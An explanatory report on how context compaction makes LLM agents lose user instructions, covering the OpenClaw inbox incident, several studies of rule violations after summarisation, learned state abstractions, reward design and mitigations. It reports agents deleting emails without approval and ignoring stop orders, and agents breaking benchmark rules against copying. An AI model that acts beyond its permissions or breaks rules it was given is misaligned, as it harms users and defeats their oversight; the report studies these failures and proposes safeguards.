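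This comparison could not reveal lost instructions, because both methods kept the original task description word for word. In OpenCode, the open-source coding tool that Salle and colleagues used, the summary replaces the user's messages too.

### A missing permission

Suppose two people ask an agent to tidy an inbox. One tells it to ask before deleting anything, and the other tells it to delete without asking. In both cases the agent reads the same 400 emails, its context window fills up, and it continues from the same summary: "Reviewed 400 emails. 120 are old promotions. Next step: clear them out." The summary leaves out the instruction about deletion, so no policy that receives only this summary can make the best choice in both cases.

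However, deleting without permission is a much worse mistake than asking unnecessarily. Suppose deletion is worth 10 with permission and −100 without it, and asking first is worth 8 in either case. If a share p of users want the agent to ask, deleting is worth 10 − 110p on average. The best policy for the merged state is therefore to ask unless p is below 2/110, or about 1.8 per cent. But this summary presents deletion as the next step, which makes the agent less likely to ask.

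If the designer scores the agent only by how many promotions it removes, deleting all 120 without asking earns the top score in both histories. Training on that score would give the agent no reason to keep the rule in its summary, and testing on it would not reveal that the rule was missing.

### The OpenClaw incident

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described a failure of this kind on X. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that the request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). The test had run for weeks, according to Goldman (2026) in the *Fortune* article *AI agents that do your work while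 you sleep sound great*.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to move old emails to the trash while she sends messages at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. ordering it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes there, Tom's Hardware reports in *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

It is unclear how much the agent deleted and whether Yue got any of it back. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The explanation comes from Yue, and these reports do not reproduce the summary, so readers cannot check what it left out. Another possible cause is that some "be proactive" instructions remained in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*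 quotes Yue as saying that she had earlier removed all the ones she could find, but might have missed something.

Compaction also does not explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, since those messages were only minutes old. Some readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Her messages contained other words, which may be why they did not trigger it.

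Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested Yue's explanation under controlled conditions. They gave an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and nearly the same instruction. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it, and a scripted user told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. They produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with differently worded prompts.

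The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations. Only 5 of the 20 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 8 per cent of the continuations from those 5 summaries, compared with 37 per cent from the other 15. Losing the instruction raised the risk, although the agent still deleted nothing in most of the continuations without it.

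Wang and colleagues then repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, which reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time. Missing information therefore caused much, but not all, of the problem.

### Lost rules and steady scores

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often models break a rule after their history is summarised, using seven models and nine tasks. Each task set a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked the model to do something that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its input. After the history was summarised, the models broke the rule in 30 per cent of trials. Chen checked the summaries for five of the models. These models never broke the rule when the summary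 included it, but did so in 38 per cent of trials when the summary left it out.

Most of the violations involved rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit. The violation rate for these rules rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, compared with 6 points for prohibitions that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a production database. Chen deliberately used a tight word limit for summaries. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 per cent.

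Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, to separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the agent. The table shows the share of trials in which the agent broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looks safe when it works from its own summaries but not from those of the other two models. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser rather than the agent. The first row suggests that the agent matters too, although each cell has only 15 trials.

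Salle and colleagues studied much longer tasks, running OpenCode with several frontier models from early 2026 and triggering compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the threshold made no measurable difference to task scores, even though GPT-5.4 averaged at least 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at replicating research papers when compaction came early, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. The study covered only a few tasks per benchmark, with two runs per setting, so it could easily have missed small effects.

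The summaries preserved rules much less reliably than scores. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program but may not copy the original, use the internet or derive its code from the original. These three rules appear only once, in the user's first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so an omitted rule does not come back. The average may also rise partly because the later summaries come from a different mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although both had instructions to preserve constraints.

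The goal and the unfinished code were still on disk, so an agent could recover them by rereading its files. The rules were not on disk, and the benchmark's main score counts only how many tests the new program passes. This does not show that forgetting a rule led agents to cheat, because cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, and an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

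Estimates of how often instructions survive compression vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 instructions into long conversations and found that summaries and other compression methods kept only 17 per cent on average. Salle and colleagues examined 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions and found that 81 per cent survived. However, more than a third of the constraints described features to build, which are part of the task, and summaries omitted only 6 per cent of those. They omitted 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues' instructions also had little to do with the surrounding conversation, and most of the models they tested were smaller.

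### Searching for a smaller state

A designer can also search for a good abstraction instead of asking a model to write a summary. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, keep the agent fixed and search for a program φ that updates its state at each step:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁),

where oₜ is the new observation and aₜ₋₁ the last action. The agent receives sₜ and a separate description of the task, but not the history.

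They require φ to preserve the agent's overall success, which is a weaker condition than preserving its action values or its choice of action. The agent may behave differently as long as it still completes about as many tasks. If J is the success rate and T the average number of input tokens per step, the search maximises

J(φ) − λT(φ), subject to J(φ) ≥ 0.9 × J(full history),

with λ = 0.0005. The state must also be smaller than the one produced by the simple program that the search starts from.

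The search is a genetic algorithm in which a language model alters one existing program or combines two. The agent then attempts the training tasks with the new program. If the program falls short, the model compares the failed runs with runs that used the full history and suggests what information is missing. The program gets up to three repairs, and the best version is added to the pool.

Chittepu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of ten task types in two text-based environments, a household and a science laboratory. They compared the programs with ACON, an earlier method that learns guidelines for writing summaries. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average number of input tokens.

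| Task | Full history | Learned program | ACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place an object | 100%, 281 | 96%, 82 | 100%, 183 |
| Heat and place an object | 74%, 555 | 85%, 172 | 25%, 201 |
| Place two objects | 90%, 430 | 86%, 402 | 42%, 203 |
| Classify living things | 50%, 395 | 44%, 169 | 38%, 239 |
| Study forces | 42%, 394 | 75%, 412 | 50%, 208 |

For two objects and for forces, the search found nothing better than a list of up to 40 recent steps. The improvement on forces is due to chance, because episodes there last at most 40 steps and both agents had the same information. Over three runs on 254 new tasks of all ten types, the learned programs averaged 81.9 per cent and the full history 80.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. A window of recent steps with about the same number of tokens averaged 71.9 per cent, so the choice of what to keep mattered as well as the length.

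The input shrinks more on longer tasks. In a navigation task of up to 576 steps, the learned program cut the average input from 3,967 tokens to 218, with no statistically significant change in success over 50 episodes.

The programs are readable, so the researchers could hide one part of the state at a time and measure the effect. When they hid the record of which objects were clean, success on the cleaning task fell from 73 to 4 per cent, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. The agent had never mentioned this record in its reasoning, so checking which parts of the state it mentioned would not have shown that the record was essential.

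The method needed 5,948 trial episodes to find the ten programs. A program that suffices for one agent may also fail for another, much as the location-only state in the T-maze worked only for an agent that kept to its usual routes. When Chittepu and colleagues gave the household programs to Qwen-3.5 without a new search, its average success rate fell by 1.5 percentage points, again within the margin of error.

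### What a reward for good memory can miss

The search rewards success and penalises tokens, so it can favour dropping a rule that seldom matters. The rules that Chen protected from compaction took up about 47 tokens. At λ = 0.0005, removing that many tokens from every step adds 0.0235 to the score, so omitting them raises the overall score if the success rate falls by less than 2.35 percentage points. With 12 training tasks, the usual number in the household environment, a rule that matters in one task out of 50 has a 78 per cent chance of never coming up. Chittepu and colleagues protect the original task description by keeping it outside φ, but this does not cover an instruction that arrives partway through the task.

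Other developers use reinforcement learning to train the model to manage its own memory. Salle and colleagues describe several examples. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, includes self-summarisation in the reinforcement learning of its Composer model. MemAgent learns to maintain a memory of fixed length while it reads a long text. ReSum trains a separate summariser and uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to work from the summaries. This training can teach a model to preserve whatever information affects the reward, but the reward may depend only on the final result.

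| Reward | An omission that lowers it | An omission that may not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | A fact needed for the answer | A request to use only certain sources |
| Software tests passed | A required feature | A ban on copying the original program |
| Task success minus a charge for tokens | The location of the target object | A rule that rarely affects success |

Penalising the agent for breaking a rule would favour summaries that retain the rule. The training tasks would also have to include enough situations in which the rule changes the right action. In Key2Door, the agent was so rarely near the door without the key that most batches provided no training signal to keep checking whether it had the key.

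### Keeping instructions outside the summary

The simplest protection is to put standing instructions where compaction cannot change them. Many tools preserve the system message, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation. When Chen put the organisation-specific rules there, compaction caused no extra violations. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from the user, 45 when they came from a memory entry and 33 when they came from a tool's output.

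OpenClaw can store instructions in a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction. After the incident, Yue's agent said it would add her request as a permanent rule, and Tom's Hardware reports that it edited this file. Saving the whole history to disk is less reliable, because an agent whose summary omits a rule has no reason to search the history for it. When Salle and colleagues gave agents a full copy of their history, no model did measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

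A developer can also copy the rules back into the input after every compaction. Chen did this with all seven models and recorded no violations. Wang and colleagues automated finding the rules. A small language model reads each message from the user, picks out instructions that should continue to apply, and adds them to a separate list, which the software attaches to every summary. The list retained between 90 and 95 per cent of the instructions, depending on the type of conversation. On questions with two possible answers, the share of responses that followed the instruction rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. On ordinary chats, a summarisation prompt that specifically asked for such instructions retained at most 38 per cent of them, compared with 90 per cent for the list.

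The list covers only what users write, so it would miss a policy that the agent reads in a document. The extractor adds rules and skips duplicates, but it has no step for removing a rule that the user has withdrawn. An agent could then keep asking for permission it already has, which is usually less harmful than deleting something without permission.

An agent can still break a rule that is in its input, as it did in 13 sessions of Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment. A stricter safeguard is to enforce the permission requirement in the software that carries out the agent's actions. That software could block the delete command until the user presses a button, whatever the summary contains. In the experiment, the command ran whenever the agent called it.
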